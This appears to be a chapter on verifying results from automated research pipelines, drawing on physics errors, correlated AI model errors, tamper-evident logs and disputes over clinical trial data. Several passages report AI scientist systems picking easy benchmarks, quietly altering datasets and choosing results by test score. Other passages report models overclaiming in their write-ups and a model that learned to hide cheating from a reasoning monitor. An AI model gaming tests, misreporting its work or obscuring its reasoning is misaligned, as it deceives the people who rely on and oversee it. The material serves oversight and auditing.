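Some physicists suspected that CERN's long pulses of protons made the neutrinos' departure times uncertain. CERN therefore sent much shorter pulses, and OPERA timed 20 more neutrinos, which arrived 62 nanoseconds early. This ruled out the suspected error, but the detector still used the same clock.

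The team then found that a fibre-optic cable carrying the time signal to that clock was not fully plugged in, which delayed the signal by about 73 nanoseconds. A smaller fault in the clock partly offset the delay. Another detector in the same laboratory, ICARUS, had timed seven neutrinos from the same beam with its own electronics. Their arrival times matched travel at the speed of light to within about 10 nanoseconds.

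A neighbouring detector, LVD, also helped to date the fault in OPERA's clock. Muons from cosmic rays sometimes passed through both detectors. By comparing the arrival times over several years, the two teams found that the clock had been off by about 73 nanoseconds from 2008 until the end of 2011. A rival team analysing OPERA's recorded data would have used the wrong times, however carefully it worked.

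### The mass of the W boson

A second team can reveal an error without showing which team made it. In 2022 CDF published the most precise measurement yet of the mass of the W boson, a particle that carries the weak nuclear force. The result, 80,433.5 ± 9.4 MeV, was about seven standard deviations above the standard model's prediction and well above earlier measurements. The Tevatron had closed in 2011, so nobody could collect more data of the same kind.

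In 2023 Grannis expected no comparably precise check of the W boson mass until physicists built a new electron–positron collider, but the CMS experiment produced one the next year. *High-precision measurement of the W boson mass with the CMS experiment* (2024) reports a mass of 80,360.2 ± 9.9 MeV, close to the Standard Model prediction.

The two values differ by 73.3 MeV. If their errors are unrelated, the uncertainty of the difference is √(9.4² + 9.9²), or about 13.7 MeV, which puts the values 5.4 standard deviations apart. Any positive correlation between the errors would make the gap harder to explain, because shared errors cancel when one value is subtracted from the other. At least one collaboration has almost certainly missed or underestimated an error. CDF is more likely to have done so, since CMS agrees with the prediction and with the other experiments, but nobody has identified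 a mistake in CDF's analysis that accounts for the difference.

### Rival teams inside a company

Grannis suggests that laboratories that can afford only one detector could send its raw data to two independent collaborations. Each would write its own software and do its own calibration and analysis. He believes this would have corrected the mistakes on his list.

That seems too hopeful for the Ωb, because a second team looking at the same events might well have seen the same fluctuation. It would also have been useless against OPERA's cable. But it should catch programming errors, bad calibrations and biased choices of data, and a company could do it fairly cheaply because copying a pipeline's output costs almost nothing. Several parts of a pipeline could have separate teams:

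- **Analysis.** Two teams receive the same raw data and write their own code. Neither sees the other's result until both have finished.
- **Calibration.** A standing group tests the models and instruments on known cases, and every project has to use its figures. The group should not report to anyone whose project depends on them.
- **Laboratory work.** The second team makes its own samples and measures them on different equipment.
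- **Reference data.** The teams use different databases where they can. Two teams checking the A-Lab's powders against the same list of ordered crystals would both have mistaken known compounds for new ones.

It is harder for a company to give two teams separate interests in the result. Members of ATLAS and CMS work for universities and laboratories around the world, and they gain credit by proving the other collaboration wrong. Two teams in one company have the same employer and may both own shares in it. If they disagree, a manager can publish the more exciting result and ask the other team to continue investigating.

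An outsider could reduce this danger by collecting each team's result before the teams compare them, with the company agreeing in advance to publish both. A checker should also ask what equipment, data and software the teams shared, when each learned the other's answer, and who could have stopped a dissenting report.

### Errors that AI models share

If AI models do the analysis, a team can get a second opinion by using another model. The independence of that opinion depends on how companies built the two models, and companies train most models on much of the same text with similar methods.

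*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices among them would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models from different companies. Buying the two best models may therefore be a poor way to get independent opinions.

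Later measurements support this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote could not identify which one.

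Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies to judge how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one contradicted the other. The mean correlation between their errors was 0.39. By the formula for shared error, the nine models count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more like them could not raise the total above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the models were unanimous, they were right 91 percent of the time.

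Those figures may exaggerate the problem. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people, and many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so the models may sometimes have shared a reasonable reading. People also share errors, but to a lesser extent. The equivalent figure for human annotators was 5.8 votes.

Forecasting gives an even higher correlation. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 568 questions about future events, all since settled. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so averaging all three models removes only about 15 percent of the variance. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because when something surprising happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, even if they have never seen one another's work.

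Models can share mistakes and still analyse the same data differently. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes 150 agents that tested six hypotheses about the quality of a financial market on the same trading data. Agents built on the same model consistently favoured certain measures, and much of the variation therefore came from differences between models. Running one model many times would have hidden that variation. A second model therefore helps show how far a result depends on one model's habits, even if it can't rule out a mistake common to both.

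Disagreement between agents can also reveal problems that a reviewer would miss. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), researchers gave AI agents different personas, and the agents drew different, often opposite, conclusions from the same data. Individually, 86 percent of the reports passed review by other AI agents, and 78 percent satisfied a majority of human experts. A checker who received only one report would probably have found nothing wrong with it.

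Moreno and colleagues gave their particle physics agents an internal review modelled on those of real physics collaborations. Separate agents criticised the physics, the statistics and the figures, and one was deliberately not shown the project's rules. The reviewers caught a draft that overstated its conclusion, but they all ran on the same model as the agents that wrote it. Such a reviewer can notice a slip or an exaggeration but may have the same gaps in its knowledge as the author.

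Moreno and colleagues repeated the Higgs analysis with two other models, one from OpenAI and a newer one from Anthropic, and the new results were compatible with the first. But one of the new results was below zero, and the uncertainties were so large that the agreement is weak evidence on whether the models make the same mistakes. The researchers also ran each model only once.

A checker can measure how much two models' errors overlap by giving both models a test whose answers are hidden from them. Suppose each model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong. If their errors were unrelated, they would have about 10 wrong answers on the same questions. If they have 60, the correlation between their errors is (0.06 − 0.01) / (0.1 × 0.9), or about 0.56, and the pair is worth about 1.3 independent votes. The test questions have to resemble the finding being checked, because the overlap may differ from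 one subject to another.

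## Counting the attempts and reading the record of the run

Rival teams and hidden-answer tests can show that a pipeline's methods are sound, but not how many attempts the owner made before getting the result it announced. That number determines how strong the result is as evidence.

### What one success out of many is worth

Suppose a pipeline tests whether a compound slows the growth of a bacterium. The test has a 5 percent chance of coming out positive if the compound does nothing (its significance threshold) and an 80 percent chance if the compound works (its power). A positive result is therefore 0.80/0.05 = 16 times as probable if the compound works, which is the likelihood ratio. If one such compound in ten works, the odds before the test are 1 to 9. A positive result raises them to 16 to 9, a probability of 64 percent.

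Suppose the owner ran 20 independent tests of the same compound and reported only the best. If the compound does nothing, the probability that all 20 come out negative is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent, so the owner has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one positive to report. If the compound works, at least one positive is almost certain. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/0.64, or about 1.6, and the probability that the compound works rises only from 10 to 15 percent. Drug companies misled doctors in much the same way by publishing favourable trials and withholding others.

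| Independent attempts | Chance of at least one success if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the claim is true, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 16 | 64% |
| 2 | 10% | 9.8 | 52% |
| 5 | 23% | 4.4 | 33% |
| 10 | 40% | 2.5 | 22% |
| 20 | 64% | 1.6 | 15% |
| 100 | 99% | 1.01 | 10% |

A checker who can see all 20 results learns far more. A compound that works should give about 16 positives in 20 tests, and one that does nothing should give about one. If the owner's reported success was the only positive, the likelihood ratio is 16 × (0.20/0.95)¹⁹, or about 1 to 450 billion. The full record then almost completely refutes the claim, although the success would weakly support it if the owner hid the failures. Real attempts are seldom independent, because a pipeline often reanalyses the same data, so 20 attempts usually provide less evidence than 20 independent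 tests would, and the true ratio is less extreme.

The calculation is different when a pipeline tests many claims once each. Suppose it screens 1,000 compounds, of which 10 work. It should find 8 of those 10, along with about 50 that do nothing, so only about 14 percent of its positives are real. Each positive still has a likelihood ratio of 16, but the starting probability was only 1 percent. Retesting just the 58 or so positives once on fresh samples would leave about six real ones and two or three false ones, but the owner would have to agree to run the tests.

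When the owner discloses the number of attempts, a checker can apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by that number. For 20 attempts, a 5 percent threshold becomes 0.25 percent, which keeps the chance of at least one false success at about 5 percent. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026) point out in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* that the correction is needlessly strict when the attempts overlap.

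### The look-elsewhere effect

Physicists searching for a particle of unknown mass make many attempts at once, because chance could produce a bump anywhere on their graph. They call this the look-elsewhere effect. The local p value is the probability that background alone would produce an excess that large at the mass where it appeared. The global p value is the probability that background alone would produce one that large anywhere in the search range. The global value divided by the local value is the trial factor. When ATLAS found the Higgs boson, the local p value was 1.7 in a billion, or 5.9 standard deviations (sigma). Allowing for every mass between 110 and 600 GeV multiplied the p value by about 100 and reduced the significance to 5.1 sigma.

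The most direct way to find the global p value is to simulate many data sets with no signal, run the whole search on each, and count how often it finds an excess as large as the real one. At five sigma this takes around ten million simulations. Grosso and colleagues explain a shortcut that the physicists Eilam Gross and Ofer Vitells developed from earlier work in statistics. Plotting the strength of the evidence against mass gives a wavy line, and each point where the line rises through a given height is another place where background could be mistaken for a signal. The global p value is at most the local one plus the average number of these crossings in data without a signal. About 100 simulations are enough to count crossings at a low height, where they are common, and a known formula gives the number at greater heights.

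For a search that fits only the strength of the signal at each mass, the result is roughly

trial factor = 1 + 1.25 × N × Z

where Z is the local significance in sigma and N is the effective number of separate places where a bump could appear. In Gross and Vitells's example N was 5.58, so a local excess of five sigma has a trial factor of about 36.

Deciding what counts as "elsewhere" is harder. Grosso and colleagues observe that a graduate student may count only the masses in one analysis, while the head of a search programme counts every analysis in the programme and the director of the laboratory could count every experiment on the site. A three-sigma excess that excites the student may therefore mean nothing to the director. By convention, physicists correct only for the range of their own analysis. *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma* (2013) advises them to settle the procedure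 in advance and define the global p value exactly in their paper. The count needed for wider corrections may not exist. Chekanov and Weik (2026), in *On the Statistical Interpretation of Discoveries in LHC Data*, note that it is difficult to establish how many distributions physicists have examined in all the published work from the collider.

### Why physicists wait for five sigma

Particle physicists could not count their attempts, so they set a very high threshold for statistical significance. In 1968 Arthur Rosenfeld surveyed claimed discoveries of new particles, many of which nobody had been able to confirm. He estimated that the field was producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year, enough for chance alone to produce several four-sigma bumps and hundreds of three-sigma ones. Enthusiastic physicists who had seen a small bump could make this worse by adjusting their selection of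 events until it grew. Rosenfeld advised theorists to wait for nearly five sigma.

A program called GAME showed how easily chance could fool an expert. Grosso and colleagues retell the story from Luis Alvarez's Nobel lecture. The program hid an experimenter's real graph among a hundred that a computer had generated from a smooth curve. The first experimenter to try it judged two of the fakes significant and dismissed all the other graphs, including his own.

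A five-sigma fluctuation has a probability of about 1 in 3.5 million, so with 100,000 potential bumps a year, chance should produce one about every 35 years. The same threshold would protect readers of a pipeline's results without an exact count of the attempts. If an owner tries 10,000 analyses of data that contain no effect, a 5 percent threshold produces about 500 false successes, while five sigma produces 0.003 on average. For an effect of a given size, five sigma requires about nine times as much data as a one-sided 5 percent threshold (1.64 sigma), because significance grows with the square root of the sample size. An owner can often get that much data from simulations, but usually not from experiments on patients.

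Junk and Lyons say that a five-sigma threshold effectively rules out fluctuations as an explanation for a false discovery. It doesn't rule out systematic errors, which can produce any level of significance, as when OPERA's loose cable produced a six-sigma result. Junk and Lyons also describe a newer way that attempts can go uncounted, in which several teams train different machine learning models on the same data and the collaboration publishes whichever gives the lowest p value. They advise choosing the analysis with the best expected sensitivity, which physicists can calculate without looking at the outcome.

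Even a single machine learning analysis can contain many attempts. A flexible model fitted to all the data can fit a fluctuation anywhere in it, and Grosso and colleagues say that the usual shortcuts for finding the trial factor then fail. Running the whole search on data without a signal still gives the right answer, although the owner may have to retrain the model each time. A checker therefore doesn't need a count of the attempts, because running the pipeline on scrambled data measures its false alarm rate. But the test works only if the owner treats the scrambled data exactly as it treated the real data, with the same retries and the same rule for choosing a winner, and the checker needs a record of the original run to confirm this.

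### What the logs of two AI scientists contained

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) is the best study of what such records reveal. It examines two open-source "AI scientist" systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which take a research task and produce a finished paper. It checks them for four faults: choosing easy benchmarks (the standard data sets on which researchers compare methods), letting test data leak into training, reporting only flattering measures, and picking the winner after seeing the test results.

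The task was invented to make sure it was not in any model's training data. Each example was a row of coloured shapes, accepted or rejected according to a hidden rule. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. The systems had to develop a method for learning the rule from examples.

For the benchmark test, Luo and colleagues listed 20 data sets at several levels of difficulty, in random order and under meaningless names, and asked each system to choose four. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82 percent of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 chose about evenly across the difficulty levels until the researchers added the best known score on each data set. The easiest level then rose from 18 to 47 percent of its choices. It favored the easy data sets because their existing scores were high, and a reader of the final paper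 could not have known that it had passed over harder ones.

To check whether test data was leaking into training, researchers secretly flipped 20 or 30 percent of the test labels, so that a method that had not seen those labels could score no more than about 80 or 70 percent. Five of The AI Scientist v2's 20 runs scored above that limit, three of them at 100 percent. The logs and code showed no sign that the system had trained on the test data. It had cut down the data sets it was given or made up new ones, and it sometimes left this out of the paper. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs and did not disclose it in either.

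The third experiment tested whether a system would report only the more flattering of two equally good measures of accuracy, using test data corrupted to make one look worse. Agent Laboratory's choice depended instead on which measure the instructions listed first. With one measure listed first, it reported that measure alone in all 20 runs, whether or not it was the flattering one. With the other listed first, it usually reported both. The AI Scientist v2 sometimes ignored both measures and used its own. Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse, but a reader who sees only the better result is misled just as badly when the omission is accidental.

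The fourth fault is the most serious, because both systems have it built in. Researchers normally train a method on one part of the data, use a second part to choose between versions, and use the test data only once, at the end. Luo and colleagues took five finished attempts from each of 20 projects, ranked from best to worst on every part of the data. They then swapped the test scores, so that the attempt with the best training results had the worst test score and vice versa, and asked each system to choose again. A system that ignored the test scores would have made the same choices as before.

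| | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, swapped | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the attempt best in training | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82% | 31.5% |
| Chose the attempt worst in training | 1% | 10% | 0% | 49% |

When the worst attempt happened to have the best test score, The AI Scientist v2 chose it almost half the time. This best-of-many problem occurs within a single project, so it inflates the reported score even if the owner runs the system only once.

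### How much the logs help

Luo and colleagues then tested whether an outside auditor could find these faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of them faulty, and told a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, what to look for. The model was right 51 percent of the time when it saw only the paper, which is no better than chance, and 74 percent of the time when it also saw the logs and code.

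From the paper alone, the auditor raised an alarm on 47 percent of the faulty projects and 44 percent of the sound ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.06, so an alarm was almost no evidence of a fault. With the logs and code, it raised an alarm on 78 percent of the faulty projects and 30 percent of the sound ones, a ratio of 2.6. If one project in five is faulty, an alarm at that ratio raises the probability of a fault to 39 percent, and a clean verdict lowers it to 7 percent. These verdicts are useful for deciding which projects to examine more closely, but they are far too weak to establish whether a particular project is faulty.

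A newer model would probably do better than these figures. But the researchers had to plant some of the faults by editing the code and logs, and planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. The auditor also received accurate and complete logs, which an owner who wants to hide an attempt will not supply.

Most developers do not release such logs. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 runnable research systems and found that 83 percent had released their code, but only 38 percent had released the random seeds or the traces of their runs. A seed is the number that starts a program's random choices, and without it a rerun may take a different path. A trace records what the system did during the run that produced the paper, which the code alone cannot show. The sample covers publicly documented systems, mostly for research on AI itself,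 where releasing everything is easy. A company with a private pipeline will probably release less.

The pipeline's own write-up is a poor substitute for the record of the run. The research group Epoch AI asked leading models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after experiments costing thousands of dollars, and that the models' write-ups overstated the results. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier test of nine models on real scientific requests. Overclaiming was the most common failure, appearing in 31 percent of the assessments, and all nine models scored higher for their writing than for their scientific accuracy.

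### What a usable record contains

Many journals ask authors to disclose that they used AI, but this does little to help others check the work. Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure* (*PLOS Biology*), objects that such statements leave out which choices the AI shaped, and proposes keeping a short record during the work so that others can check those choices. UC OSPO Network's *who did the thinking* describes a review of 547 environmental science papers that used language models. The papers routinely named the model but almost never recorded which of its suggestions the researchers had accepted, rejected or revised.

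Mendoza's *AI-Use Documentation Template* (2026) sets out a fuller record for a university course. Students note what they asked the AI, the output they got, what they predicted before running it, what they kept and rejected, and how they checked it. The prediction is the most valuable item, because nobody can reconstruct it honestly afterwards.

*Against mandatory prompt disclosure in AI-assisted scholarship* argues that journals should ask for detail only where readers need it to judge the work, and that a writer who used AI to correct grammar should not have to hand over every prompt. This is sensible, but it does not exempt a pipeline that only its owner can run, because the article also calls for detailed documentation, with prompt logs where appropriate, when AI collects or analyses the data.

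For such a pipeline, a checker should ask for:

- the question, the analysis and the criterion for success, entered before the run began
- every run that started, including those that crashed or that somebody stopped, and why
- the exact versions of the model, code, data and other software, with the random seeds
- every instruction that a person gave along the way
- the rule for choosing what to report, and the results that it passed over.

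The software versions matter because missing software was the largest single cause of failure in a study that Brueckner and colleagues cite. In that study, researchers tried to rerun 10,388 published biomedical notebooks (files that combine code with its results), all of which listed software that could still be installed. Only 1,203 ran without an error, and 879 gave the original result. The A-Lab's reporting of the runs themselves was better than most, since its article counted the failed targets and recipes along with the successes.

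### Who writes the record

If the agent doing the research also writes the log, the log is only the agent's own account of what it did. Brueckner and colleagues work for K-Dense, a company whose research assistant keeps two records. The agent writes a notebook of its hypotheses, decisions and conclusions. A separate program logs every action the agent takes, with the time, the model, the inputs, and a fingerprint of each file the agent read or wrote. The agent has no tool for writing to this log.

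The program labels a link "inferred" when it cannot determine which action changed a file, and "declared" when the link rests only on the agent's own report. A checker can give less weight to links with either label. The company acknowledges that the log leaves out software versions and random seeds, and that it does not yet cover computing that the agent sends to rented machines. The log also shows only which files a command changed, not what happened inside the command.

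A log of actions is necessary because a model's written reasoning can leave out what matters. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating, and penalised it when its written reasoning revealed that it meant to cheat. The model learned to keep such plans out of its reasoning but often still cheated.

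Baker and colleagues advise developers not to put strong training pressure on a model's written reasoning. A checker should therefore ask whether the owner ever penalised the pipeline's models for their reasoning. The log of opened files is better evidence of whether a model took a shortcut, such as reading the test answers, than any explanation from the model.

### Hash chains

The owner also holds the log that the watching program writes, and could edit it before showing it to anyone. Cryptography can make such edits detectable, and the basic tool is a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, the one K-Dense uses, produces a 64-character fingerprint. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files that share one.

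A hash chain links the entries of a log in this way:

1. The program writes entry 1 and computes its fingerprint.
2. It copies that fingerprint into entry 2, and then computes the fingerprint of entry 2 as a whole.
3. It continues in the same way, so that every entry contains the fingerprint of the one before.

Suppose the log has 100 entries and the owner deletes a failed run from entry 40. The fingerprint of entry 40 changes and no longer matches the copy in entry 41. If the owner updates that copy, the fingerprint of entry 41 changes and no longer matches the copy in entry 42, and so on to the end of the log.

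The owner can alter an entry and then correct every later fingerprint in the chain. Recomputing a chain of a million short entries takes a laptop a few seconds, and the new chain is as consistent as the old one. The owner can also cut off the last 30 entries without breaking any link. A chain therefore protects a log only if somebody else holds its latest fingerprint. If the owner sends that fingerprint to a journal every evening, the owner can rewrite at most the current day's entries without being caught. The journal learns nothing about the research, because nobody can work back from a fingerprint to the log.

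An intact chain shows only that nobody changed the entries after the journal received the fingerprint. It doesn't reveal entries that were false when they were logged, or runs that the program never logged, which leave no gap.

### Time-stamped commitments

An owner can use the same tool to prove that it fixed a plan before seeing the results. It writes down the analysis and the criterion for success, computes the fingerprint of the file, and sends it to a time-stamping service, which signs the fingerprint together with the date. After the experiment, the owner publishes the file, and a checker computes the fingerprint again. If it matches the signed one, the plan existed in exactly that form on that date.

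If a file is very short, others may be able to work out its contents from its fingerprint. For example, if it contains only the word "yes" or "no", anyone can compute both fingerprints and see which one the owner sent. The owner should therefore add a long random number to the file and reveal that number along with the plan.

The owner may have made other commitments and never opened them. An owner facing ten yes-or-no questions could separately seal all 1,024 possible sets of answers, wait for the results, and open only the correct set. The checker should therefore insist that the owner lodge every commitment in one public registry, under its own name, and should count those left unopened. An owner could still cheat by lodging commitments under a second name. The time stamp also shows only that the plan was written by that date, so the owner may already have run the experiment and known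 the answer.

### Attestation by hardware

A log entry may record that the owner ran a certain program on a certain data set, but the entry could be invention. Some processors can provide evidence of the run itself, which engineers call remote attestation. It works roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key into each chip and publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise signatures made with it.
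2. The checker sends the owner a fresh random number, so that the owner cannot reuse an old report.
3. The owner loads the program into a protected part of the chip, which the rest of the computer cannot read or change. The chip computes the program's fingerprint.
4. The program reads the data, computes their fingerprint, runs the analysis, and passes the chip the fingerprints of the data and the result, along with the checker's number.
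5. The chip signs all of these together, and the owner sends the signed report to the checker.
6. The checker verifies the signature and compares the program's fingerprint with that of code that the checker has read.

If everything matches, the named code produced the named result from data with the named fingerprint. The owner can keep the data private, which makes the method attractive to companies.

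This guarantee is strong but narrow. The fingerprint identifies the data but can't show that they came from real patients or a working instrument, and attested code can still contain mistakes. If the program calls a model on another machine, the report covers the model's answers only as inputs, unless that machine provides its own report. The guarantee also depends on the manufacturer and on the physical security of the chip. Security researchers have extracted signing keys from commercial processors more than once, and here the person with the strongest motive to try has physical access to the chip.

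Attestation also doesn't stop the owner from running the program 20 times with different random seeds and sending only the best report. The checker can prevent this by requiring the program to use the checker's random number as its seed. If nothing else in the program is random, every run then gives the same answer.

### Runs that never reached the log

None of these methods detects an attempt made on another computer with the logging turned off. A checker can look for signs of one in records kept for other purposes, such as bills for rented computing, the usage counter on an instrument, or orders for chemicals. If the log accounts for 400 hours of computing and the project was billed for 9,000 hours, the owner should explain the difference. There may be an innocent reason, since developing a pipeline takes many trial runs, but those trials may also have been attempts at the claim.

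If fresh data are available, the checker can avoid the problem by having an outsider withhold them until the owner has committed to one analysis. However many analyses the owner tried on the old data, none could have been fitted to chance patterns in the new data, so a success in the compound test would have its full likelihood ratio of 16.

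## Obtaining the underlying records: the fights over clinical trial data

Outsiders can rarely collect new data on a drug. A large trial takes years and can cost tens of millions of dollars, and once doctors believe a treatment works, they may think it wrong to give patients a placebo. The records of the original trial belong to its sponsor, usually the company that sells the drug. Researchers who want to check a trial must therefore get its records from the sponsor or a regulator, and they have fought for access for decades.

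A drug trial leaves four main kinds of record:

- The journal article runs to about ten pages.
- The clinical study report, which the company writes for regulators, runs to hundreds or thousands of pages. It includes the protocol (the plan for the trial) and far more detailed results.
- The patient-level data are spreadsheets of each participant's measurements.
- The case report forms are the pages on which doctors recorded what happened to each patient.

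Germany's institute for assessing medical treatments, IQWiG, checked study reports and journal articles for items such as how patients were assigned to treatments and which side effects they had. According to *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency*, the study reports gave complete information on 90 percent of these items, and the journal articles on only 46 percent.

### Antidepressant trials in the regulator's files and in the journals

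The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives the protocols and patient-level data from the trials that companies submit for a new drug, and its statisticians redo the main analyses. Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had reviewed drugs for the agency, used its reports to measure selective reporting. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), he and his colleagues traced 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, from the FDA's files to the journals.

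| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in line with that judgement | Published as positive despite it | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

The FDA considered 51 percent of the trials positive. A doctor who read every published article would have counted 94 percent as positive (48 of 51). Trials that the FDA judged positive led to a positive article 97 percent of the time, and those it judged negative or questionable did so 31 percent of the time. A positive article was therefore only about 3 times as likely after a positive trial as after a negative or questionable one, which is its likelihood ratio.

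The drugs still beat placebo in the FDA's data, but by an average of 0.31 standard deviations instead of the 0.41 in the journals. Turner and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2022 for four newer antidepressants. They found that journals had reported about half of the negative trials accurately and had exaggerated the drugs' benefit by roughly half as much as before.

The problem may persist. In November 2026 the psychiatrist Kevin Kennedy wrote in *The FDA considered the key Auvelity trial negative* that the *American Journal of Psychiatry* had published a trial of the antidepressant Auvelity as clearly positive, although the FDA had judged it negative. He spent more than 200 hours reading FDA documents, trial documents and legal filings to make the comparison.

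### Tamiflu

Tamiflu (oseltamivir) is an influenza drug made by the Swiss company Roche. By 2009 the United States had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth of it for a pandemic, and health agencies in several countries said it would reduce complications such as pneumonia. *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012) traces most or all of these claims to a single 2003 article that pooled ten Roche trials. The FDA knew of the same trials and had concluded that they did not show a reduction in complications. It made Roche say so on the label, but never publicly challenged the other US health agencies that claimed otherwise.

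Doshi and his co-authors belonged to a team that reviewed influenza drugs for Cochrane, an international network that summarises medical evidence. An earlier version of their review had relied on the 2003 article. In 2009 Keiji Hayashi, a Japanese paediatrician, pointed out that eight of its ten trials had never appeared in full, so nobody could check them. The team asked Roche for the data, and Doshi and colleagues later published the company's reasons for withholding them:

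- In October 2009 Roche said that the request might conflict with another group's analysis.
- In December 2009 it said that the reviewers had refused to sign a confidentiality agreement. The agreement would have made them keep all the data secret, along with the existence of the agreement itself. The same month Roche publicly promised "full study reports" within days.
- In August 2010, having sent about 3,200 pages, it questioned the reviewers' independence and said that it had already released more than was usual.
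- In January 2011 it said that they had all the data they required, although it had not sent the trial protocols.
- In April 2011 it said that detailed review was a job for regulators.

The last reason depended on the regulators having the details. But the European Medicines Agency (EMA) lacked the full study reports of at least 15 Tamiflu trials, apparently because it had never asked for them.

Roche released its full reports in 2013, more than three years after promising them. The resulting review, *Oseltamivir for influenza in adults and children* (2014), used 20 trials in its main analysis. It found that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms by 16.8 hours, from about 7 days to 6.3, and found no significant effect on hospital admissions. Patients given the drug reported pneumonia less often, but the difference was not significant in the five trials that used a more detailed form to diagnose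 it. With the drug, about four more patients in every hundred had nausea and about five more vomited. In 2017 the World Health Organization moved Tamiflu from the core to the complementary part of its list of essential medicines.

Joanna Dobson and colleagues (2015) reached a different conclusion in *Oseltamivir treatment for influenza in adults*, a second analysis, which used patient-level data from nine Roche trials with 4,328 patients. A group that Roche supported funded the work. Among patients whose tests confirmed influenza, 0.6 percent of those on Tamiflu went into hospital, compared with 1.7 percent on placebo. Fewer of those on Tamiflu needed antibiotics for chest complications, and their symptoms ended 25 hours sooner.

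The two analyses give nearly the same result for all patients, whether or not they had influenza. Dobson and colleagues found that Tamiflu shortened these patients' symptoms by 17.8 hours. The two teams disagree mainly about whether to count only confirmed cases. Counting only those cases makes sense for measuring how the drug affects influenza, but doctors often have to prescribe before they have a test result. The Cochrane team also suspected that Tamiflu interferes with the antibodies that some tests detect. If so, the confirmed cases in the Tamiflu and placebo groups were no longer comparable.

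A 2023 *JAMA Internal Medicine* meta-analysis of 15 trials counted only confirmed cases, as Dobson and colleagues had, and still found no clear reduction in hospital admissions. The trials mostly recruited people with mild illness, so they cannot show whether Tamiflu saves the lives of severely ill patients. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* notes that observational studies suggest it does, and recommends the drug for hospitalised patients. Access to the records shifted the dispute from whether to believe Roche to which patients to count, but did not end it.

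### Study 329

In the 1990s SmithKline Beecham, now GSK, ran Study 329, which tested the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) on adolescents with major depression. The 2001 article on the trial, published in the *Journal of the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry* with Martin Keller as first author, called the drug "generally well tolerated and effective" (Doshi 2015, *The BMJ*). In 2004 New York's attorney general sued GSK for suppressing and misreporting trial data on the drug, according to *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*. GSK settled and agreed to post trial results online.

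*Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed the trial using the study report, the patient-level data and some of the case report forms. Doctors had randomly assigned 275 adolescents to paroxetine, imipramine (an older antidepressant) or placebo. After eight weeks, scores on a standard depression scale had fallen by 10.7 points with paroxetine and 9.1 with placebo. The 1.6-point difference was not statistically significant, and the protocol had set 4 points as the smallest difference that would matter to patients.

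The reanalysis of paroxetine's benefit matched the figures in GSK's study report. The protocol had named two main outcomes and six secondary ones, and paroxetine did not beat placebo on any of them. The only significant results in the 2001 article were on four outcomes that the protocol did not mention. According to the study report, an analysis plan had added them about two months before anyone knew which patients had received which drug. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for that plan and never received it. A time-stamped record of the plan would have shown whether the four outcomes were added before the treatments were revealed.

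The harms were harder to find. Keller and colleagues reported suicidal or self-injuring behaviour in 5 patients on paroxetine and 1 on placebo. Le Noury and colleagues counted 11 on paroxetine and 2 on placebo. The company had mostly classified such events as "emotional lability". The 2001 article also combined psychiatric side effects with headaches and dizziness. Because headaches and dizziness were common in every group, this made the difference between paroxetine and placebo look smaller.

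Some side effects appeared on the case report forms but not in the study report. GSK provided about 77,000 pages of forms through a remote desktop that showed one page at a time and did not allow printing. The team spent about a thousand hours on a third of the forms, mostly those of patients who had left the trial early, and found at least a thousand pages missing.

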